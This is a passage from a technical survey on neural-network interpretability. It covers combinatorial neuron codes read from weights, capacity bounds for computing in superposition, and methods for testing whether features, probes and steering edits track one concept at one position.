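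This design assumes the plain form of the linear representation hypothesis. Because a concept's block never changes, the decoder always adds the same vector for it, so the ten numbers give it no more freedom than one would. A prompt with a blond woman and a brown-haired man would get the same code as one with the hair colours swapped, which is the binding problem again. The SAE can avoid this only if the list contains separate entries for "blond woman" and "blond man", and then it has to learn each pair separately.

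A structured method could instead learn the concepts, the positions and the way they combine. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest factoring a finished list of SAE features into products of simpler parts. This would need fewer labels than the supervised methods, but it assumes that features for the same concept in different positions are related in a regular way. If the network's vectors for "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" are unrelated, the method can't factor them into shared parts.

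## Codes of neurons read from the weights

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on the activations used to train it. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) look for features in the weights instead. They sort a trained network's weights and biases by sign and search for recurring patterns.

The feature channel coding hypothesis is that a layer computes each feature on a small set of neurons, called the feature's code. Every input that the feature depends on connects to those same neurons. One neuron can belong to several codes, so its activity alone doesn't show which feature is present. But different codes have few neurons in common, so the activity of a whole code usually does.

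### How many codes fit

Suppose a layer has 16 neurons, each feature's code consists of four of them, and no two codes share more than one neuron. The 16 neurons form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Each code contains six pairs, and no pair can appear in two codes, so the layer can represent at most 120 / 6 = 20 features.

The number of codes can reach 20. If the neurons form a 4 × 4 grid, the four rows and four columns make eight codes. The other twelve come from three more ways of dividing the grid into groups of four, each with one neuron from every row and every column. Each neuron then belongs to five codes.

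An observer reads a feature as present when its whole code is active, which can lead to errors when several features are active together. For example, if the features for all four columns are present, all 16 neurons are active, so the features for the rows seem to be present too. Three active features can never cause such an error, because each covers at most one neuron of an absent feature's four-neuron code. Four active features have a 7% chance of covering the code of any given absent feature. Since 16 features are absent, the observer would see about one false feature on average.

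Twenty features on 16 neurons is only four more than one neuron per feature would allow, but the advantage grows with the number of neurons. Under the same rule, 64 neurons can represent 336 features and 256 neurons can represent 5,440. Letting codes share two neurons would raise the number for 16 neurons from 20 to 140, but two active features could then turn on all of a third feature's neurons and make it look active too.

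### How a code computes an AND

In one of Adler and colleagues' examples, neurons 4 and 10 both compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), where each input is 0 or 1. The result is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so these two neurons are the code for "x₃ and x₆". The code is visible in the weights because x₃ and x₆ both have positive weights to neurons 4 and 10.

A small formula shows what happens when codes overlap. Let the network compute "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)", with neurons A and B as the code for the first clause and B and C as the code for the second:

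| Inputs that are on | A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1) | C = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1) | Sum | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | false |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | true |
| x₃, x₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |

B gives a false signal when x₁ and x₃ are on, because these inputs belong to different clauses. But A and C stay at zero, so the sum is only 1, and an output unit with a threshold of 1.5 classifies every input correctly.

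Using three neurons to compute two clauses saves no neurons, but the 16-neuron arrangement can compute 20 clauses of two inputs each. A true clause gives a sum of at least 4. Three inputs from three different clauses give at most 3, so a threshold of 3.5 works as long as no more than three inputs are on. Four inputs from four different clauses can give 6, which would turn the output unit on even though no clause is true.

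Trained networks also learn codes for evidence against a clause. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) describe two patterns in networks trained on formulas with four inputs per clause. Neurons that raise the output have positive weights on all four inputs. Neurons that lower it have one positive and three negative weights, so they respond when one input is on without the other three.

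Adler and colleagues used such patterns to recover a formula from a trained network's weights. Each code represents a whole clause, so these codes are closer to Thorpe's neurons for coloured shapes than to separate neurons for colour and shape. The code for "x₃ and x₆" need not share anything with a code for "x₃ and x₇".

### Four ones in a row

Adler and colleagues also studied a network that detects four consecutive ones anywhere in a string of bits. The concept is a run of four ones, and its position is where the run starts. The target is again a formula with one clause for each starting position (bits 1 to 4, or bits 2 to 5, and so on). But neighbouring clauses now share three of their four inputs, so their codes are harder to separate.

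The method extracts a code for each starting position from the weights, then uses a decoding rule to predict from the codes whether the network will report a run. An invented example shows how this works. One neuron has a weight of 1 on each of bits 1 to 5 and a bias of −3, so it is active when at least four of those bits are on. Another does the same for bits 2 to 6. Both have positive weights on bits 2 to 5, so together they can serve as the code for a run that starts at bit 2. If the rule is that the whole code must be active, it gives these results:

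| String | Neuron for bits 1–5 | Neuron for bits 2–6 | Run from bit 2, according to the code | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011110 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 111010 | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| 110111 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |

The code therefore predicts a mistake on 110111. Adler and colleagues compared their decoding with the network's own errors. This comparison is useful because predicting those errors requires knowing something about how the network works, whereas anyone can write a rule that detects runs perfectly without looking at the network. But strings that almost contain a run may be difficult for many methods, so some shared errors would be expected even if the codes were wrong.

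Separate codes for each starting position amount to a table of concept-at-position pairs. To show that the network reuses one concept of a run, researchers would need to find a single rule that turns the weights for one starting position into the weights for any other.

### How codes form and compete

Finding a code's sign pattern in the weights is not enough to show that the network uses it. With random weights, all four inputs of a clause have positive weights to a given neuron 1 time in 16, so a layer of 32 neurons has about two such neurons per clause before training. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Hänni and colleagues proved in 2024 that random layers can even make every AND of two inputs readable, using a readout built from the signs of the weights. Adler and colleagues found better evidence when they observed codes appearing during training as performance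 improved.

Bebchuk and Shavit followed individual codes through training, mostly in layers of 16 or 32 neurons. For each pair of a neuron and a clause, they counted how many of the four weights had the wrong sign for a code or were too weak. In ordinary networks with 32 neurons, 59% of the pairs that ended up with a code had at most one such weight at the start of training, compared with 39% of all pairs.

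That comparison combines two patterns. Four random signs are within one sign of all-positive 31% of the time, but within one sign of some pattern with one positive and three negatives 69% of the time, so a surplus of codes with the second pattern could explain part of the gap. But Bebchuk and Shavit also tracked the patterns separately in networks with some weights removed, and future codes started closer to their final form for both.

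Many promising places never develop a code, especially on neurons where many other clauses are also close to having one. In one run, a code moved from a neuron that would otherwise have had four codes to a less crowded one. Training seems to select codes that can coexist, rather than just strengthening those that are nearly complete.

This may help to explain the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains a small subnetwork that can learn nearly as well by itself. To find one, researchers train the whole network, choose which weights to keep, reset those to their initial values and train again. Bebchuk and Shavit compared such a subnetwork with others:

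| First layer | Weights | Accuracy | Codes shared with the full 32-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all weights | 256 | 0.707 | – |
| 32 neurons, random half of weights | 256 | 0.736 | 20% |
| 32 neurons, half chosen after training | 256 | 0.767 | 53% |
| 32 neurons, all weights | 512 | 0.771 | – |

If a code counts only when it is on the same neuron, the chosen half recovers far more of the full network's codes than a random half does. The chosen half is also nearly as accurate as the full network, though it shares only about half of the full network's codes, so different sets of codes can work about equally well.

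The competition also limits how many clauses a network can learn. Adler and colleagues found that networks reached this limit at about two coding neurons per clause, and that they had no alternative method when their codes no longer fit.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of crowding by spreading the same number of weights over more neurons. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy on a formula with eight clauses of four inputs each. They then split each neuron in two and divided its inputs between the halves. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each clause's inputs together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

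A random split helps because two clauses collide on a neuron only if all eight of their inputs reach it. Kong and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting each neuron in two cuts collisions to about 1/128 of their previous number. But a random split can also break up a clause. If each input goes to either half at random, a clause's four inputs stay together only one time in eight, so with eight original neurons, the chance that no neuron keeps the whole clause is about one in three. This probably accounts for some of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

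### Larger networks and unknown features

Kong and colleagues also tried the split on image classifiers, including a convolutional network and classifiers of up to five layers that take CLIP vectors as input. Accuracy again improved, most in narrow networks. On these tasks, however, grouping inputs by similar weights worked no better than grouping them at random, so they conclude that their grouping probably did not recover the true features. The results support the idea that crowding hurts performance, but they don't show that the codes in these networks can be read. Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

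A small network that computes with continuous values provides better evidence that codes occur outside Boolean tasks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, in which a 50-neuron network had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When they trained it on squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned overlapping codes of five to seven neurons per input.

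They also moved one input's activation pattern onto the neurons of another input's code. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the one for the second input. This is good evidence that the network uses the codes, though its outputs were also too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

The main obstacle to reading codes from the weights of larger models is the lack of a complete list of features. In some of Bebchuk and Shavit's networks, a matrix C₀ mixes the inputs before they reach the layer. The layer's own weights W₁ then show no visible pattern, and the codes appear only in the product W₁C₀, which can't be calculated without knowing the direction of every feature. Bebchuk and Shavit point out that the decoder of a sparse autoencoder could serve as C₀, but any composed or absorbed features would then distort the codes. Reading codes from the weights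 can therefore replace learning features from activations only when the features are already known.

Most work on such codes has so far used small networks. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses two-layer networks to study whether methods for deleting knowledge remove it or only suppress its expression. Adler and colleagues later retitled their paper *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, which describes its scope more accurately. Bebchuk and Shavit likewise limit their claim to "a small neural network computing Boolean formulae".

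### Storing features and computing them

A layer can store far more features than it can compute. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves this with a counting argument. Storing features only requires recording which ones are active, while computing new ones also requires weights that specify which inputs each new feature depends on.

Rearranging a million features into a given order, with only one or two active at a time, requires specifying one of 1,000,000! possible orders, which takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, a single square layer needs about 2.3 million weights to store that many bits, and therefore at least 1,520 neurons. By contrast, 20 on-off neurons are enough to record which one of a million features is active.

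Adler and Shavit show that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features for tasks such as this one or a list of ANDs. The bound assumes a constant number of layers and a constant number of bits per weight. It holds for any activation function, and even for networks that make some mistakes, but it applies only when the outputs must be in a specified order.

They also give a construction that comes close to this limit. Each AND gets a random code, and both of its inputs send their signals to that code, much as in the trained networks. Averaging over the code reduces interference, and a threshold removes the rest.

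These codes work well only if each input belongs to few ANDs. An input that belongs to many has to activate all of their codes, and with enough ANDs, most of the layer is active. The construction instead gives each such input its own code, which all its ANDs can share. The number of neurons also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that are on at once.

Removing errors after every stage also allows many layers to be chained. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts this method with a construction by Hänni and colleagues that keeps approximate values and can imitate circuits of width about d^(3/2) with d neurons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 100 neurons could imitate a circuit of width 1,000 with that construction, whereas Adler and Shavit's method could compute nearly 10,000 features.

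A different limit applies when every AND has its own output unit and only the vector they all read has to be small. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how long this vector must be if each feature has a random direction. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give these approximate lengths for reading every AND of two features:

| Requirement | Threshold midway between one and two active inputs | Best threshold and weights |
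|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors close to zero | 2,580 | 1,520 |
| Almost always no errors at all | 2,190 | 1,370 |

It is easier to almost never make an error than to keep the average number of errors close to zero, because errors come in groups. If interference makes one absent feature look active, every AND that pairs it with an active feature can fail at once. These cases may be rare, but each one adds many errors to the average.

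## Testing whether a feature tracks one concept at one position

The label "B in second place" is only a hypothesis about a feature, whether the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a probe or a network's weights. The feature could instead respond to B in any position, to the whole string AB, or to something that usually accompanies B in second place. To test the label, a researcher needs inputs that separate these possibilities, a score for each feature, checks on any probes, and edits that show whether the network uses the feature.

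### Inputs that separate the positions

For strings of two letters, the simplest test set contains AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. On this set, a feature for "B anywhere" correctly predicts whether the second letter is B 75% of the time, since it is wrong only on BA. If the letters usually match, so that AA and BB each make up 45% of the inputs and AB and BA 5% each, the same feature is right 95% of the time, and the accuracy of a feature for "B in first place" rises from 50% to 90%. Both features look like good detectors of B in second place only because the two letters are correlated.

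The solution is to choose the letter in each place independently. Sentences need more care, because grammatical role and word order tend to go together. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, separate the two with groups of four sentences, along these lines:

| | Doctor first | Doctor second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor as agent | The doctor treated the lawyer. | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. |
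| Doctor as patient | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | The lawyer treated the doctor. |

Each row and each column has one active and one passive sentence, so the doctor's role and position can't be inferred from voice alone. But "by the doctor" occurs in only one of the four sentences, and a feature for that phrase could be mistaken for a weak detector of agents. Dawlah and colleagues also use other constructions, such as relative clauses, which makes shortcuts like this less useful.

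Overlapping positions can also weaken the withheld-pair test from the letter networks. Suppose the sentences used for a fit never have "doctor" as the subject but do have it in a phrase just after the subject. McCoy and colleagues point out that if the network encodes word order as well as grammar, these sentences can provide some information about the withheld pair of "doctor" and subject.

### Scoring a feature

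Mutual information, written I, measures how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity disappear when we learn another. The uncertainty itself is called entropy, written H, and is 1 bit for an evenly split yes-or-no question. To score a feature, a researcher computes its mutual information with the concept in each position, then takes

normalised gap = (I(feature; best position) − I(feature; second-best position)) / H(feature)

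*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov et al., 2020) introduced the average of this score over the places in a message, called positional disentanglement. In the paper's experiments, one network describes an object to another in an invented language, and the score is high if the symbol at each place in the message reveals a single attribute of the object. The version here uses a feature in place of the symbol and a position in place of the attribute.

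For the four equally likely strings, the scores are:

| Feature | Active on | Bits about first place | Bits about second place | Entropy | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B in second place | AB, BB | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B anywhere | AB, BA, BB | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 |
| The string AB | AB | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Letters differ | AB, BA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"B anywhere" is active on three strings out of four, which gives it an entropy of 0.811 bits. If the first letter is B, the feature is always active. If the first letter is A, the feature is active half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the first letter provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about the feature. By symmetry, so does the second.

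A gap of 1 shows that a feature depends on one position, but not that it tracks one concept. In door codes, a feature for "6 or 7 in third place" has a gap of 1, but its precision as a detector of 7 is 50%, so a researcher should also check precision and recall.

A low positional score doesn't show that a network will fail on new combinations. Chaabouni and colleagues found scores from 0.02 to 0.72 among invented languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations in one setting. A high score was more informative, since 90% of all the languages that scored above 0.5 had more than 80% accuracy on new combinations.

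The older mutual information gap, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), is computed for each position instead of each feature. It finds the two features that carry the most information about the concept at that position, and divides the difference between their amounts by the concept's entropy. This penalizes codes that spread a position over several features. But as *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) points out, it doesn't directly measure whether a feature mixes several positions. A feature with a different value for each of the four strings carries 1 bit about each position. If no other feature carries any information, the code gets a perfect score, even though that feature represents whole strings.

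The mutual information gap can also be 0 for a good representation. Suppose a network has 40 features for four-digit door codes, one for each digit in each place. The ten features for the third place each carry 0.469 bits about the digit there, so the top two tie. Testing each pair of digit and place separately solves this. When the test is whether the third digit is 7, the feature for that pair still carries 0.469 bits, but the next best carries only 0.016, and the gap is 0.97.

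A third approach, DCI, trains a probe to predict the concept in each position from all the features, and measures how important each feature is to each prediction. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, define its three scores as follows:

- **Disentanglement** is 1 minus the entropy of a feature's importance across positions, scaled so that equal importance for all positions scores 0. With two positions, importances of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53.
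- **Completeness** is the same calculation for one position across features. It is 1 if a single feature is enough.
- **Informativeness** is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

A rotated code can have perfect informativeness and a disentanglement of 0, so the scores are needed together. Eastwood and colleagues therefore add a fourth score, explicitness, which is high if a very simple probe can read the concepts.

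Correlated positions distort these scores too. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested DCI and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each concept with its best-correlated feature and averages the correlations. When the true factors were highly correlated, a thoroughly mixed code scored up to 0.97 on MCC, while DCI's disentanglement score could fall close to 0. MCC also underrates codes that spread one factor over several features. A code that stored each factor as a sine and a cosine, much like the circles for digits, scored about 0.85 even though every factor was fully recoverable.

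A small test set can also make an unrelated feature appear to track a concept. The best of m unrelated features correlates with a concept by chance at roughly √(2 ln m / n) on n inputs, according to Joshi and colleagues' formula. For 16,000 features and 200 inputs, this is about 0.3. A researcher should therefore choose the feature on one set of inputs and score it on another.

Estimating mutual information takes even more data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 10,000 inputs and sorts each feature's values into 20 bins. With that many inputs, an unrelated feature seems to carry only about 0.01 bits of information about a digit, but with 200 it would seem to carry more than half a bit. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels shows how much of a score is due to chance.

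### What a probe learns by itself

A probe may be accurate because it has learned the task from its training labels, rather than because the network represents the concept in a usable form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with labels that have no linguistic meaning. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones:

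| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorizing random ones, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A similar control for a probe that reads the third digit of a door code would assign a fixed random label to each combination of the first two digits. If the probe learns those labels, it can combine the digits itself.

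Another control is useful when each position has its own vector, as in a transformer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying in an activation from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer. Copying works more often for activations from earlier positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the study shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but nothing else. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat the shuffled-label controls by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

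Low selectivity can come from the activations rather than the probe, because a random tag depends only on which word it belongs to, and the activations encode that. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method, which adds a prompt to a language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested that it was the most selective.

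### Moving a probe to new contexts and positions

One kind of transfer, called cross-condition generalization, changes what is in the other positions. For example, a researcher can train a probe to tell A from B in second place using only strings that start with A, then test it on strings that start with B. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies this test to eight conditions split into two groups of four. The classifier is trained on three conditions from each group and tested on the remaining one from each, and the accuracy is averaged over all 16 possible held-out pairs.

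*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) describes a related measure, the parallelism score, which shows whether a network encodes a feature in the same way whatever the other features are. The score compares the directions in which the vector shifts when that feature changes. In the earlier image encoder example, changing red to blue moved the vector by (−4, 2) for cubes and (−4, 6) for spheres. The cosine similarity of these shifts is 0.87, where 1 would mean that they have the same direction.

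Successful transfer to new contexts is evidence against a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of concepts, but not evidence that the network reuses concepts across positions. Transfer would also succeed if the network summed unrelated vectors, one for each concept at each position.

Testing whether a network reuses the same code for letters in different places requires changing the position. If each token has its own vector, a researcher can train a probe to identify letters in first place and test it on the vectors for letters in second place. If the network represents B as e(B) plus a tag for its place, the probe should work after the researcher subtracts the average vector for each place. Success suggests that the two places share a code for letters, but some of this sharing is built into the input vectors, as with the nouns in GPT-OSS. The result is more interesting if the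 probe transfers better in later layers than on the input vectors, or if the vectors contain letters copied from other tokens.

A probe trained at one position can fail at another even when the codes at the two positions are related. Suppose the network represents the letters A and B as (1, 0) and (0, 1) in first place, and rotates both by 90° in second place, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The difference between A and B is then (1, −1) in first place and (1, 1) in second. These directions are perpendicular, so a probe trained on the first place does no better than chance on the second. A researcher can look for such a relation by learning the rotation from some letters and testing it on others.

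If one vector holds the whole list, we need a different test. A probe that works by unbinding, like those Zhang and McCoy constructed, reads only the position it was made for, so a probe for the first letter will still read the first letter when we score its answers against the second. If the letters are independent, the probe should therefore fail this test even if the network uses a perfect tensor product representation. High accuracy on the second letter would suggest that the letters are correlated or that the probe detects "B anywhere".

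The right test changes only the unbinding vector and keeps the rest of the probe. In the first worked example of a tensor product, this means replacing (1, −1) with (0, 1). If the new probe identifies letters in second place that did not appear there in the data used to fit the probe, each of those letters must have the same code across places. This is a form of the withheld-pair test.

### Editing one concept and measuring the others

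Reading a concept accurately doesn't show that the network uses it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probes' accuracy at reading syntax from language models did not predict the models' performance on grammar tests, even for subject-verb agreement. Editing the concept in the network's activations provides more direct evidence, but the researcher should measure the effects on every concept and position, not just the intended ones. Researchers did this for Othello-GPT's output after editing its activations, by counting wrong and missing moves over the whole board.

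An edit can also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. Dawlah and colleagues pushed activations along a direction that separates agents from patients, then asked who performed the action. Such a push might make "doctor" a more likely answer in every sentence. If the log-odds of "doctor" are 4 when the doctor is the agent and −4 when the doctor is the patient, the push might change them to 5 and −3, which leaves the difference at 8. A push that changed the patient into an agent would bring the two log-odds closer.

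The controls for these pushes were equally strong pushes along a random direction, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and the direction for someone not in the sentence. On two of the three models, the real pushes moved the answers the intended way. But they didn't change the difference between agent and patient sentences any more than the controls did.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured side effects on several concepts at once. They used a small grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels:

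- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other.

One experiment used sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and domain. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 or 1 in the training data, and kept all concepts uncorrelated in the test data. They trained linear probes and four kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the differences between pairs of activations.

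Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9, but their MCC dropped sharply after that. The SSAEs' MCC stayed about the same even at a correlation of 1. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for all the SAEs, but completeness was low. Most features responded to a single concept, but reading a concept well usually took about ten features.

These scores suggest that changing a feature should affect only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense", and set it to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the last layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Selectivity here is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes to other concepts. (This is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.) Independence compares the intended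 change with the changes to the same value when they steered features for other concepts. The averages were:

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
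| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects, summed over seven to nine other values, typically exceed the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, the average side effect is only about 15% as large as the intended change, compared with about 43% at a selectivity of 0.29. The top-k features are therefore more specific than they appear from their scores, but the others have substantial side effects. Stronger correlation in training did not consistently make the scores worse.

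Some of the side effects may come from the strength of the edits, which set a feature to five times its maximum, a value it never reaches normally. The probes on the last layer may also be inaccurate on such unusual activations. Equally strong edits along random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the features. The choice of feature doesn't seem to be the main problem, because selectivity was slightly lower when Mueller and colleagues instead picked the features with the most influence on the last-layer probes.

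They also steered two features at once, and the combined effect matched the sum of the separate effects almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. This is consistent with the nearly additive effects that Ma and colleagues found for SAE features on simple tasks, but features can have additive effects without being selective. Suppose one feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and of positive sentiment by 1, and another raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2. If using both raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 3, the effects are perfectly additive, even though the science feature also changes the sentiment.

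### Tests, rival explanations and controls

| Test | Claim it supports | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature has a normalised gap near 1 | It depends on one position | It responds to several concepts there, or won a search by chance | Check precision and recall for the named concept on new inputs |
| A probe reads the concept at its position | The activations contain the concept | The probe memorized the task or detects only the position | Random labels, and labels shuffled within each position |
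| The probe works whatever is in the other positions | The network doesn't use an unrelated vector for each combination | Each concept-at-position pair has its own unrelated vector | Withhold pairs from the fit |
| A factored probe fits with few dimensions | Positions share parts of their code | The probe could fit unrelated vectors too | Fit the same probe to a random code |
| A probe for separate token vectors works in a new position | Positions share a code for the concept | The token's input vector is the same everywhere | Compare with the input vectors |
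| The fit predicts withheld pairs | The network's code reuses concepts and positions | Overlapping positions gave the pairs away | Withhold the concept from the overlapping positions too |
| An edit changes the intended answer | The network uses the feature | The edit favours one answer everywhere, or any edit that strong would work | Compare contexts, and use random edits of equal strength |
| The edit leaves other concepts unchanged | The feature is specific | It changes concepts that nobody measured | Measure more concepts and the rest of the output |
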